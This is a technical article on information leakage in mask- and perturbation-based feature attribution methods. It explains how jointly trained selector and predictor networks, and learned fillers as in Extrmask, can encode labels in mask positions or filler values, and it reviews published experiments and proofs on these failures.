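# Information leakage in learned perturbation models

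## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by marking the parts of the input on which the prediction depended. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, the readings in a time series or the words of a text. Many attribution methods remove features and measure how much the prediction changes. Some use a second neural network to alter or hide features, which can lead to a fault called information leakage. The second network can encode the answer in the values it writes into the input or in the pattern of what it hides. The region it marks then looks important even though the evidence was elsewhere.

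*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. Accuracy figures will not reveal this, but removing parts of the picture can. If painting over the bear hardly changes the "polar bear" score, the bear contributed little, and painting over the snow will make the score drop sharply. The classifier here is the explained model, which is the trained model whose prediction somebody wants to understand. It stays fixed while its input changes.

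*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found this principle in 26 existing methods and traced it to Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter to the prediction. If an image shows snow both in front of a bear and behind it, removing either patch alone may change nothing, so a thorough method has to try removing features in groups. With d features there are 2^d possible groups, which is more than a million for twenty features.

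### Something has to fill the gap

Most models accept only complete inputs. A loan model needs a number in every column, and an image classifier needs a colour at every pixel, so a method that removes a feature must put a filler in its place. Covert and colleagues list the usual fillers: zero, a default such as grey or the feature's average, a blurred copy of the original, a random draw from the feature's values elsewhere in the data, or a generative model's prediction of the missing part from the rest.

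A mask, written m, records what stays. It holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". For an original input x, the altered input is

Φ(x, m) = m · x + (1 − m) · filler

with the multiplication done feature by feature. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two. A pixel of brightness 0.8 with a filler of 0.4 and a mask value of 0.25 comes out at 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The blend has a practical purpose: gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, improves numbers in small steps, and it can search a sliding scale where it could not search a row of on-off switches.

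No filler is neutral, because the explained model responds to whatever it receives. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region plain green may supply evidence for grass, and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. For time series, Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives the example of a signal with spikes at regular intervals. Any one of these spikes is probably unimportant, but replacing it with an average breaks the pattern, which may change the prediction and lead the method to report wrongly that the spike mattered. Enguehard's remedy is to let a network learn the fillers, which creates other problems. Blurring leaves too much information in place, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain. Covert and colleagues require that the output stay the same whatever values the removed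 features had, and by that standard blurring does not fully remove any feature.

### Keeping little, or removing little

After choosing a filler, a method still has to find a good mask. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) turned this search into two optimisation problems, which they call games. We write f_c for the score that the explained model gives to the class of interest, c.

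- **Preservation:** keep as little as possible while the score holds up. Minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x, m)).
- **Deletion:** remove as little as possible while the score collapses. Minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x, m)).

The term with λ is the sparsity penalty. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, hence the amount of input kept, and ‖1 − m‖₁ is the amount removed. Without the penalty, both problems have useless solutions, because keeping the whole picture preserves the score and removing the whole picture generally destroys it. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score. In the preservation game, raising one mask value by 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the penalty, so it improves the objective only if the score rises by more than 0.1λ.

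The two games can select very different regions of the same image. Dabkowski and Gal give an example with several seals. The smallest region sufficient for the class is a small part of one seal's face, including the whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident of "seal" when it sees only that region. The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger, because it has to cover every seal. Neither region is the only correct answer to what mattered, and Dabkowski and Gal look for a mask that does reasonably well at both games.

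Fong and Vedaldi also encountered a problem that recurs in much of the later work. Neural networks respond erratically to certain small, structured changes that rarely occur in real pictures, and the optimiser found such changes. In one image, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it introduced sharp artefacts into the sky instead of removing a pole. These masks lowered the score as required but did not mark any evidence. To make such patterns hard to produce, Fong and Vedaldi computed the mask at low resolution and enlarged it, penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the picture slightly at random so that finely tuned patterns would no longer work.

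### Where the mask comes from

Fong and Vedaldi optimise a separate mask for each input while keeping the explained model fixed. Their standard setting takes 300 gradient steps per image, which is slow. A mask fitted to a single image can also exploit its peculiarities.

Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a selector, a network that takes the whole input and outputs the mask. They trained it once, on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, using a fixed classifier to score its masks. The training objective favours small, smooth masks that leave the class recognisable in the kept region and improbable in the rest of the image. After training, the selector doesn't need the classifier and can process more than a hundred images a second. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives a single formulation for this design and the one-image-at-a-time design,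 in which the search is over either one mask or the weights of a masking network.

Dabkowski and Gal knew that a selector could in theory produce adversarial masks that score well without explaining the prediction. They expected this to be hard in practice for a single network that has to produce masks for all images. To make it harder, they filled the removed regions at random with either a blurred copy of the picture or a random colour with noise, each half the time.

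A third design drops the fixed model from the scoring altogether. The selector is paired with a new network, the predictor, which receives only the masked input and predicts the label from it, and the two train together on one objective, so that each adapts to the other. This is joint training. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the common objective of these methods as the average of

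log q(y | masked x) − λR(s)

which training makes as large as possible. Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the label y, s is the selection, and R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X. The selector gives every feature an importance score, and a random procedure uses these scores to pick at most k features, where the user sets k. L2X replaces the other features with zeros and trains the predictor to reproduce the explained model's output from what is left. Gradients cannot flow through the all-or-nothing picking step, so training uses a smooth approximation of it. To explain a new input, L2X runs the selector once and reports the k features with the highest scores, whereas older methods such as LIME need thousands of runs of the explained model.

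INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) lets the number of selected features differ from one input to the next. A selector network outputs a probability for each feature, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. A predictor network receives the input with the unselected features set to zero, while a baseline network trains alongside it on the complete input. According to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), the gap between the predictor's loss and the baseline's loss sets the size of the selector's update, so training doesn't need gradients through the random draw. A sparsity penalty favors small selections. The aim is a short list of features from which the predictor does almost as well as a network given the complete input.

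### Why train a new predictor at all

Masked inputs are out-of-distribution for the explained model, meaning they do not resemble its training data. This is an obstacle to scoring masks with that model, even though doing so seems more direct.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of the accuracy lost after removing input is due to the model's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures. A ResNet-50 image classifier labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of each picture was replaced with a constant value. New networks with the same architecture, trained on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each picture therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, and the original model failed mainly because it had not been trained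 on such pictures. A drop in score after removal reflects both lost information and unfamiliar input, and the two effects cannot be separated without retraining. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how the same distortion still affects LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods. Blanking out features can systematically skew a model's predictions, so that it misclassifies an input even though the relevant features are still there.

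A co-trained predictor avoids this problem because it receives masked inputs throughout training and learns to treat a zero as "missing", whereas the explained model would treat it as a real value. It also has an easier task than a predictor trained separately on random masks, which must handle every possible subset of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) identifies the exponential number of subsets as a difficulty with separate training. The co-trained predictor has to handle only the masks that its own selector produces, but this is also the design's weakness, because the predictor can adapt to patterns in those masks as well as to the data.

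### Explaining the data or explaining a model

Changing the predictor also changes what the explanation describes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They computed Shapley values, which credit each feature with the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already known. If the values of the unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones, body mass index gets no credit, as it should for a model that never uses it. If they are drawn conditional on the known ones, body mass index does get credit, because it helps predict waist circumference, which the model uses.

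Both calculations are legitimate, but they answer different questions. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little which of several correlated genes a particular model used. The experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* support this distinction. Ignoring the correlations gave loan applicants more effective advice on lowering their predicted risk, while accounting for them recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response.

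Researchers still disagree over whether to account for correlations between features by default when filling in removed values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites recommendations on both sides. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), ignoring correlations means querying the model on combinations of features that never arise in practice, while accounting for them introduces errors from the method used to estimate the missing values.

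L2X takes its labels from the explained model, so it aims to explain that model, whereas INVASE learns from the labels in the data. Neither method runs the explained model on the masked inputs. The score comes from the new predictor, which may well use a correlated feature that the explained model ignores. This is harmless when studying the data, but it could mislead someone auditing the bank's model.

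### What the objective rewards

An ideal selection S of kept features satisfies p(y | x_S) = p(y | x), so the label is as predictable from the kept values as from the whole input. For a fixed S, this means that the label is conditionally independent of the removed values given the kept ones. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. For example, a feature that always determines an evenly split yes-or-no label shares one bit of information with it.

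L2X is designed to find the k features that have the highest mutual information with the explained model's output. It cannot compute mutual information directly, so it maximises the predictor's success instead, on the reasoning that the kept values limit how well a predictor can do. This holds only if the kept values are the predictor's only information. But the masked input also shows where the zeros are, and the selector chose their positions after processing the whole input.

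*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a selector meant to show which signs point to pneumonia and which to a common cold. The selector keeps the patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither has any bearing on pneumonia, but a predictor can diagnose as accurately as if it had the full record, just from which of the two it receives. Jethani and colleagues found similar behaviour in L2X, which classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. A perturbation network also generates the values that replace the removed inputs, so it can encode the answer in those values as well. Training rewards correct predictions from little input, whether or not the model marks the real evidence.

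## Perturbations that carry the evidence themselves

Enguehard's method for time series, which later papers call Extrmask or ExtremalMask, trains a neural network to generate the fillers. It extends Dynamask, the method of *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021), which fills in each removed value from neighbouring time steps by a fixed rule, such as taking their average. Enguehard saw little reason to carry such fixed rules over from images to time series.

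A network that learns the fillers needs restrictions, as Enguehard explains. If it could rewrite the whole series, and training rewarded it for leaving most of the series empty while keeping the explained model's prediction the same, it could compress the information into a small region. The rest would look uninformative, even if it had held most of the evidence in the original series.

In an invented example, the explained model adds up six time steps, and the input is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), so the output is 4. The four ones contribute equally, so a correct explanation marks steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 as important. An unrestricted network can output (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead. The explained model still returns 4, but only step 1 looks important because the other five steps are zero. The explanation omits steps 2, 4 and 5, which supplied three quarters of the original sum. Comparing the two predictions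 would not reveal the error, because both are 4.

### Three restrictions

Enguehard's first restriction is to keep the mask and give the network control over the fillers only. The perturbation network's output, NN(x), becomes the filler in the usual blend:

Φ(x, m) = m · x + (1 − m) · NN(x)

In the example, if the mask marks step 1 as kept, that step contains its original value of 1, so the network can no longer write a 4 there.

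The second restriction, that mask values lie between 0 and 1, matters for the same reason. A mask value of 4 would turn the original 1 into 4 and bring back the compressed series.

These two rules allow the opposite failure. The network can learn to copy its input, so that NN(x) = x, and the mask can then be 0 everywhere. The altered series equals the original, so the prediction doesn't change, and the mask is as sparse as possible but marks no part of the input as important.

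To prevent copying, Enguehard adds a penalty on the size of the fillers. In the preservation game, the full objective is to minimise

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + L(f(x), f(Φ(x, m)))

The first term is the usual sparsity penalty on the mask. The second adds up the absolute values of the fillers, on the assumption that a filler close to zero carries little information. The third measures how far the prediction on the altered series differs from the original prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the perturbation network together while the explained model f stays fixed. In the documentation of tint, Enguehard's software library, both weights default to 1.

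### What smuggling costs

The table uses the six-step example to show how much protection the penalty gives. It compares three solutions that all reproduce the prediction exactly, so their loss is the sum of the two penalties, each with weight 1. The last column gives the loss after halving every value in the data, which also halves the fillers.

| Solution | Mask | Filler | Cost | Cost at half scale |
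|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the real evidence | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | all zeros | 4 | 4 |
| Put the whole sum in the filler | all zeros | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Keep step 1, put the rest in the filler | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.5 |

At the original scale, the correct solution has the same objective value as the other two. At half scale, the correct mask has the worst objective value of the three. The solution in the last row is the false explanation from the start of the section, in which the mask marks only step 1 and a value of 3 at step 2 of the filler makes up the difference.

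Keeping a step adds λ₁ to the penalty whatever its value, whereas a filler that supplies a value of size s adds λ₂s. Supplying the value through the filler therefore adds less whenever s is below λ₁/λ₂. As a result, a change of units, say from milligrams to grams, can change the explanation. Standardising the data removes the dependence on units, but copying a small value still adds less to the penalty than copying a large one. With both weights at 1, the mask for a series containing the values 2 and 0.5 would mark only the 2, although the 0.5 supplies a fifth of the sum.

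Most models don't weigh all their inputs equally, so a filler can leak information with an even smaller penalty. Suppose the model multiplied step 6 by ten before adding. Step 6 is 0 in the input, so the output is still 4, but a filler of 0.4 at that step would now supply the whole output with a penalty of 0.4. Penalizing fillers discourages leakage but does not rule it out, and the size of the penalty for leaking depends on the data and on where the explained model is most sensitive.

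### The hidden Markov experiment

Enguehard tested the method on artificial data from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states. The Dynamask paper had used the same test, and *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes how the data are generated. Each series has three features and 200 time steps. At every step the process is in state 0 or state 1, and the features scatter around averages that depend on the state. The probability of a positive label depends only on the second feature in state 0 and only on the third in state 1. The model being explained is a recurrent neural network trained to predict the labels on 800 of the 1,000 series. A correct mask marks the one feature that matters at each time step, which is 200 of the 600 cells in a series.

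Precision is the share of marked cells that belong to the correct set, and recall is the share of the correct set that the mask marks. Mask values are graded, so both measures depend on the threshold above which a cell counts as marked. The published figures therefore average over thresholds. Enguehard's method reached a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.781.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* and got a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.77 for Enguehard's method. Dynamask had a similar recall of 0.79, but its precision of 0.36 was hardly better than the roughly one third that marking cells at random would give.

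Enguehard then varied the two penalty weights, and this ablation is the most direct evidence on the copying failure. With both weights at 1, recall was 0.75. Lowering the filler weight to 0.1 while keeping the mask weight at 1 left the mask almost empty and reduced recall to 0.08.

A rough calculation suggests why. The relevant feature averages 1.6 in state 0 and −1.5 in state 1, according to the recipe in *TIMING*. With both weights at 1, the penalty is 1 for keeping a typical relevant value and about 1.5 for copying it through the filler, so keeping it has the lower penalty. With a filler weight of 0.1, the penalty for copying falls to about 0.15. These figures are only indicative, because the explained model is not a simple sum and may not need exact copies, but the recall moved in the direction they predict.

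Precision in the low-weight run was 0.95, higher than in the main experiment, so nearly all of the few cells that the mask still marked were correct. The ablation therefore shows that evidence can disappear from the mask into the filler. It doesn't show evidence turning up in the wrong place, as in the compressed series that Enguehard warned about. Missing evidence is still a serious error for someone who uses the mask to find what a model relied on, because they can't tell from a short list of correct cells that nine tenths of the cells that belong on it are missing.

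The method can also fail for reasons that nobody has explained. Jang and colleagues ran Extrmask on the same kind of hidden Markov data and measured a recall of 0.012 and a precision of 0.557. The near-zero recall resembles the result of too low a filler weight, but the precision is much lower than the 0.95 that Enguehard found in that case. Published recall figures for Extrmask on this dataset range from 0.012 to 0.781.

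The answer key is also imperfect, because it marks only the feature that enters the label formula, while the explained model must also infer from the data which formula applies. The third feature averages 0.5 in state 0 and −1.5 in state 1, so it helps to identify the state even at steps where the label depends on the second feature. A mask that marks both features may therefore describe the model correctly and still lose precision. Jang and colleagues point out more generally that a trained model is not guaranteed to rely on the cells that generated the labels.

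Liu and colleagues ran a test without this problem. They replaced the trained model with a formula that adds up the squares of known cells and ignores everything else. When only a few time steps mattered, Extrmask had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.88, compared with 0.99 and 0.67 for Dynamask. When the relevant cells differed between two groups of series, Extrmask's recall was 0.83 and Dynamask's was 0.51. Nearly every method had perfect precision, so the methods differed mainly in recall. In these tests, the mask still found most of the evidence when the fillers were learned, at least with the settings Liu and colleagues chose.

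### What the learned fillers contain

If the filler weight is too low, the network copies the input. If it is too high, a filler of zero everywhere minimizes the loss, and the method becomes an ordinary mask that fills the gaps with zeros. Learned fillers are useful only between these extremes, and in practice the method seems to operate close to the zero-filler extreme.

*On the Reproducibility of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* (2024) plotted the fillers and found that in the preservation game they mostly resemble a constant zero signal. It questioned whether learning them serves much purpose, although the method still beat every baseline in its experiments. It also revised the loss function of the deletion game, which had performed poorly in Enguehard's version. The revised game produced more meaningful fillers and sometimes better results than the preservation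 game.

Fan, Cadigan and colleagues (2024) broadly confirmed Enguehard's conclusions in a second replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, although some of their numbers differed. On the synthetic dataset they tested, the altered series were not out-of-distribution.

Liu and colleagues criticise learned fillers for staying close to the original series and so revealing its class, but their own plot of Extrmask's fillers shows values near zero. Both descriptions could be accurate for different data or different weights. The near-zero values make large-scale copying unlikely in those runs, but they are weaker evidence against leakage in general. The example with the tenfold weight shows that a small filler can have a large effect if it falls where the model is sensitive. Feeding the explained model only the fillers, with the mask at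 zero everywhere, would be a better test for leakage than looking at the fillers' size.

### Hospital records

Enguehard also applied the method to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The task is to predict from 48 hours of measurements whether a patient will die in hospital. The version in *TIMING* covers 22,988 admissions with 32 measurements each. Real patient data has no labels showing which cells matter, so the evaluation replaces the cells that an explanation ranks highest with either the measurement's average over time or zero, and records how much the model's output changes.

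Extrmask did better than the earlier methods on several measures. However, when Enguehard replaced the perturbation network with zeros, the results were close to those with the learned filler. This agrees with the plots in the 2024 replication. On this dataset, most of the advantage over Dynamask probably comes from parts of the method other than the learned perturbations.

Good results in a removal test are some evidence against leakage through the fillers. The test uses only the ranking from the mask and discards the learned fillers. If the fillers had carried much of the evidence during training, the mask would have missed it, and removing the marked cells would have made little difference.

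The size of the difference depends heavily on what replaces the removed cells. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, replacing the top 20% of cells with averages changed the model's predicted class for 1.8% of patients with Extrmask and 1.0% with Dynamask. Replacing them with zeros changed it for 5.7% with Extrmask and 2.4% with Dynamask. The model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 1.5 percentage points with averages and 10.8 points with zeros. Extrmask trains with fillers that the penalty pushes towards zero, so a test that inserts zeros resembles its training conditions, and the results with averages are arguably fairer.

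Jang and colleagues have a more basic objection to these tests. Removing many cells at once lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose one measurement raises the predicted risk by 0.2, another lowers it by 0.2 and a third raises it by 0.05. An explanation that ranks the first two highest is right, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so an explanation that ranks the third highest would score better.

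Jang and colleagues propose removing the cells one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and adding up the absolute change in the prediction at each step. Over the first 50 cells, Extrmask scored 0.204 on this measure, while Integrated Gradients, an older method that uses the model's gradients and no mask, scored 0.342. The order was reversed on the usual test, which removed 10% of cells. The model kept its prediction for 93.0% of patients after removal by Extrmask and for 97.4% after removal by Integrated Gradients. When they ranked cells by signed scores, so that the removed cells all pushed the prediction the same way, Integrated Gradients beat Extrmask on the usual test too, and the model kept its prediction for 85.5% of patients.

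Jang and colleagues' own method, introduced in the same paper, has the top score on the new measure, 0.366, so they had an interest in the choice of measure. The cancellation is still real, and it follows from both the preservation objective and the test. In a model that adds up its inputs, a 1 and a −1 cancel. Dropping both leaves the prediction unchanged and lowers the mask penalty by 2λ₁, so the mask with the lowest loss omits them. Jang and colleagues found that mask-based methods do tend to give zero importance to cells that count against the prediction.

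Another standard measure supports the same conclusion. It keeps only the highest-ranked cells and compares the model's confidence in its original prediction with its confidence on the full record. When the removed cells were filled with zeros, confidence was 6.9 percentage points higher on the kept cells than on the full record in the rerun by Liu and colleagues, and 8.4 points higher in *TIMING*. The usual scoring counts this as success. A clinician who saw only the kept measurements would think the record was more one-sided than it was, and this can happen even when the fillers are all zero.

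*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (2025) extends the method for medical use. It repeats the computation with random parts of the network switched off, to show clinicians how much the mask varies from run to run.

### Codes and triggers

In the six-step example, the leaked value was the sum of the evidence, and the explained model processed it normally. A filler can also change a prediction without containing anything a person would recognise as evidence. How it does so depends on whether the network receiving the altered input is still learning.

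In joint training, the predictor can learn any convention that lowers its loss. If the perturbation network happens to write 0.01 into a removed cell when the patient has pneumonia and 0.02 when the patient has a cold, the predictor can learn to distinguish the two illnesses by these values, and both networks then score better. The values are a code that would be meaningless to a model that had not trained alongside the perturbation network.

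*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) documents a code of this type outside the field of explanation. CycleGAN trains one network to turn images of one kind into images of another kind, and a second network to turn them back. The objective penalises any difference between the original image and the restored one. The first network learned to hide information about the original in a nearly imperceptible high-frequency signal, which the second network used to restore it. The designers had hoped that the first network would preserve the image's content in visible form. They did not specify the hidden signal, which arose because the two networks adapted to each other to reduce the penalty.

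When the explained model is fixed, as in Extrmask, no convention can develop, so the perturbation network has to find values to which the model already responds. These may be ordinary evidence, such as a copy of the input, or an adversarial pattern, which is a small, specific change that moves the prediction but would rarely or never occur in real data. Another model trained on the same data may not respond to such a pattern.

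The two mechanisms are related. The CycleGAN paper describes training the first network as training a generator of adversarial examples, because gradients from the second network indicate which tiny changes have the most effect. Joint training also makes the second network more responsive to the signal.

The swirls on a cup rim and the marks in the sky that Fong and Vedaldi found were triggers, since their image classifier was fixed. A mask alone produced them, without a perturbation network. Constant colours and noise caused such artefacts more readily than blur because they allow sharp contrasts. The swirls appeared even when the mask was optimised with a constant colour, noise and blur jointly, so random fillers may not be enough to prevent triggers either.

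Fong and Vedaldi also checked whether their final masks, which they had trained with blur and with safeguards against artefacts, still depended on fine detail. They blurred the masks further, converted them to on-off masks at a range of thresholds, and used them to remove regions from 5,000 ImageNet pictures with each of the three fillers. The classifier's score fell quickly with all three. These changes would have disrupted a finely tuned pattern, so the masks most likely covered regions that mattered to the classifier.

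An adversarial pattern is a fault in an explanation only when the explanation method introduced it. If the pattern was already in the input, a mask that marks it is correct. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for pictures altered with adversarial noise to make the classifier fail. From the masks alone, a second classifier could identify the altered pictures with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to the altered pictures restored the first classifier's original label in about 41% of 5,000 cases, which shows that its prediction had depended on the noise.

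*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) separates adversarial artefacts from the general disturbance that any out-of-distribution input can cause. It estimates the size of the general disturbance by using masks made for other images, assuming that these masks disturb the model to the same degree. An adversarial pattern may work only on the image it was optimised for, in which case this estimate could miss it. The general disturbance is also a concern for time series, where altering inputs is the dominant approach to explanation, according to *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026).

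Enguehard's penalty and the image safeguards address different faults. The penalty discourages copying because it increases with the size of the filler, but an adversarial pattern can be small and so incur little penalty. Smoothing the mask and shifting the picture at random destroy fine patterns, however large their values. They would do little against copying, because a copy of a smooth series is also smooth.

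## The choice of features as a secret code

Constant fillers such as zero cannot carry a copy of the evidence, but information can still leak because a jointly trained predictor can learn from which features it receives as well as from their values. This leakage is called encoding, and it is the fault in Puli and colleagues' example of the patient's height and hair colour.

Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, gives an example that can be checked by hand. A model receives two inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and outputs their product. If only one input is known, the product is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose the selector keeps only the first input when the product is 1 and only the second when it is −1. The predictor can then ignore the value of the kept input and always infer the product from its position. For the input (1, 1), the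 explanation marks the first feature and omits the second, although the model used both equally.

### How few features a code needs

Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint objective rewards such codes. The best possible selector keeps at most one feature of each input when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with every feature kept (Lemma 1).

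The proof constructs the code. An input with D features has D + 1 masks that keep at most one feature: one mask for each feature and one that keeps nothing. If there are no more than D classes, each class can have a different mask. The selector classifies the complete input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor learns which mask goes with which class. Predictions are then perfect, so keeping more features cannot improve them and only adds to the penalty. The kept feature need not be related to the label.

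Images can have far more pixels than such a code needs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of pictures with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The choice of one pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A selector could reserve about 78 pixel positions for each digit and choose one that lies on the pen stroke. The chosen pixel would then look reasonable while still encoding the digit.

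L2X probably needs that spare room. Lemma 1 assumes that removed features get a special marker that never occurs in the data, so the predictor can always recognise them, but L2X replaces removed features with zeros. If the image background is also zero, a kept background pixel looks the same as a removed one, so the code has to use pixels on the stroke.

The capacity grows quickly with larger selections. Karner calculates that choosing 8 features out of 16 can carry 13.65 bits, and choosing 256 out of 512 can carry 507 bits. The values of the kept features usually carry much less. In a linear regression model with normally distributed inputs, they must account for 93.75% of the variance of the output to convey two bits about it, and for more than 99.6% to convey four.

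Most real labels are uncertain even when the whole input is known, and Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to them in a further lemma. The selector now has to communicate a probability, which the predictor can look up in a list by using the mask as an index. For example, a yes-or-no diagnosis with its probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible forecasts. A patient record with 20 columns has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 masks that keep at most two columns, so two columns are enough to communicate any of the forecasts, whatever those columns contain. Unlike Lemma 1, this lemma shows only that such a code exists, not that it is the best solution.

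Positions and values can also leak information together. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Input | What the selector keeps | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | first feature, value 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | second feature, value 1 | 1 |
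| (1, 0) | second feature, value 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | nothing | 0 |

Each masked input matches exactly one row, so the predictor gets every sum right and could also reconstruct the hidden values. The selector keeps 0.75 features on average. A predictor that always received only the first feature would be right half the time.

The original theory behind L2X seemed to rule out such a code. Chen and colleagues argued that maximising mutual information across the whole dataset is equivalent to keeping, for each input, the features whose values make the model's output most predictable. Karner found that their proof wrongly treats the probability of the kept values as equal to the probability of the masked input, which also shows which features the selector kept. In the product example, always keeping the first feature satisfies the rule for single inputs as well as any choice can, but it gives the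 predictor no information, while the code gives it the full answer.

### What the trained selectors did

Jethani and colleagues trained three joint methods, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. They built BASE-X as a control for their own alternative to joint training. For each method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest features while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on complete inputs. They then scored the same selections with a second predictor, EVAL-X, which had been trained on random subsets of features and so could not have learned a selector's code.

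On MNIST, a model given the full image reached 97.8% accuracy. The second dataset contained chest X-rays labelled either normal or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For these, the selectors chose among blocks of pixels, and a model given the full image reached 78.0%. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with the X-ray figures taken from Jethani and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST, co-trained predictor | MNIST, random-subset predictor | X-rays, co-trained predictor | X-rays, random-subset predictor |
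|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

L2X kept a single pixel per digit. The brightness of one pixel cannot separate ten digits with 96% accuracy, so nearly all of the information must have come from the pixel's position. The random-subset predictor's score of 11.4% is weaker evidence, because it may be low partly because the predictor was not used to seeing single pixels. It kept each pixel with a probability of one half during training, so it usually received about 392 pixels and practically never just one.

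Images of the selected pixels show that the three methods failed in different ways. BASE-X selected only a few pixels, or none, for the digits 1 and 7. When masks serve as a code for the class, an empty mask incurs the smallest penalty, so assigning it to a common class keeps the average penalty low. The digits 1 and 7 are the two most common in MNIST, but their simple shapes could also explain why BASE-X selected so few pixels.

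INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation when there are many features. If the selection were identical for every picture, it would carry no information about the digit, and an ideal evaluator would match the co-trained predictor. The drop from 93.1% to 50.3% must therefore come from small variations in the selection, the evaluator's own errors, or both, so it is not a clean measurement of encoding.

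On the X-rays, all three methods scored at about the level of guessing. Roughly half of the 5,600 images showed an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and with only 300 test images, scores between 51.7% and 54.0% are indistinguishable from that. Doctors can diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest cavity, so a useful explanation should mark the edges of both. The three joint methods left out many of these pixels, but their co-trained predictors still came within four percentage points of the model that had the whole image.

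### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

Encoding can also damage an explanation in which every marked feature is real evidence, because it lets the selector leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control-flow features. A shorter name is switch inputs.

In their example, the data have eleven features. If feature 11 is zero or positive, the label depends on features 1 to 8. If it is negative, the label depends on features 4 to 10. Feature 11 affects every prediction, but the selector can omit it because the predictor can infer its sign from which other features it receives. Features 1 to 8 indicate that feature 11 is zero or positive, and features 4 to 10 indicate that it is negative, so the predictor applies the right formula in both cases. Including feature 11 would increase the penalty without improving the predictions.

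Lemma 2 generalises this to any label produced by a decision tree with a different set of features at each end point, or leaf. The proof compares a selector that keeps every feature on the path through the tree with one that keeps only the features at the leaf. Both allow the best possible prediction, because the leaf's set of features identifies the leaf. The objective is therefore higher for the second selector, by λ times the difference between the two penalties.

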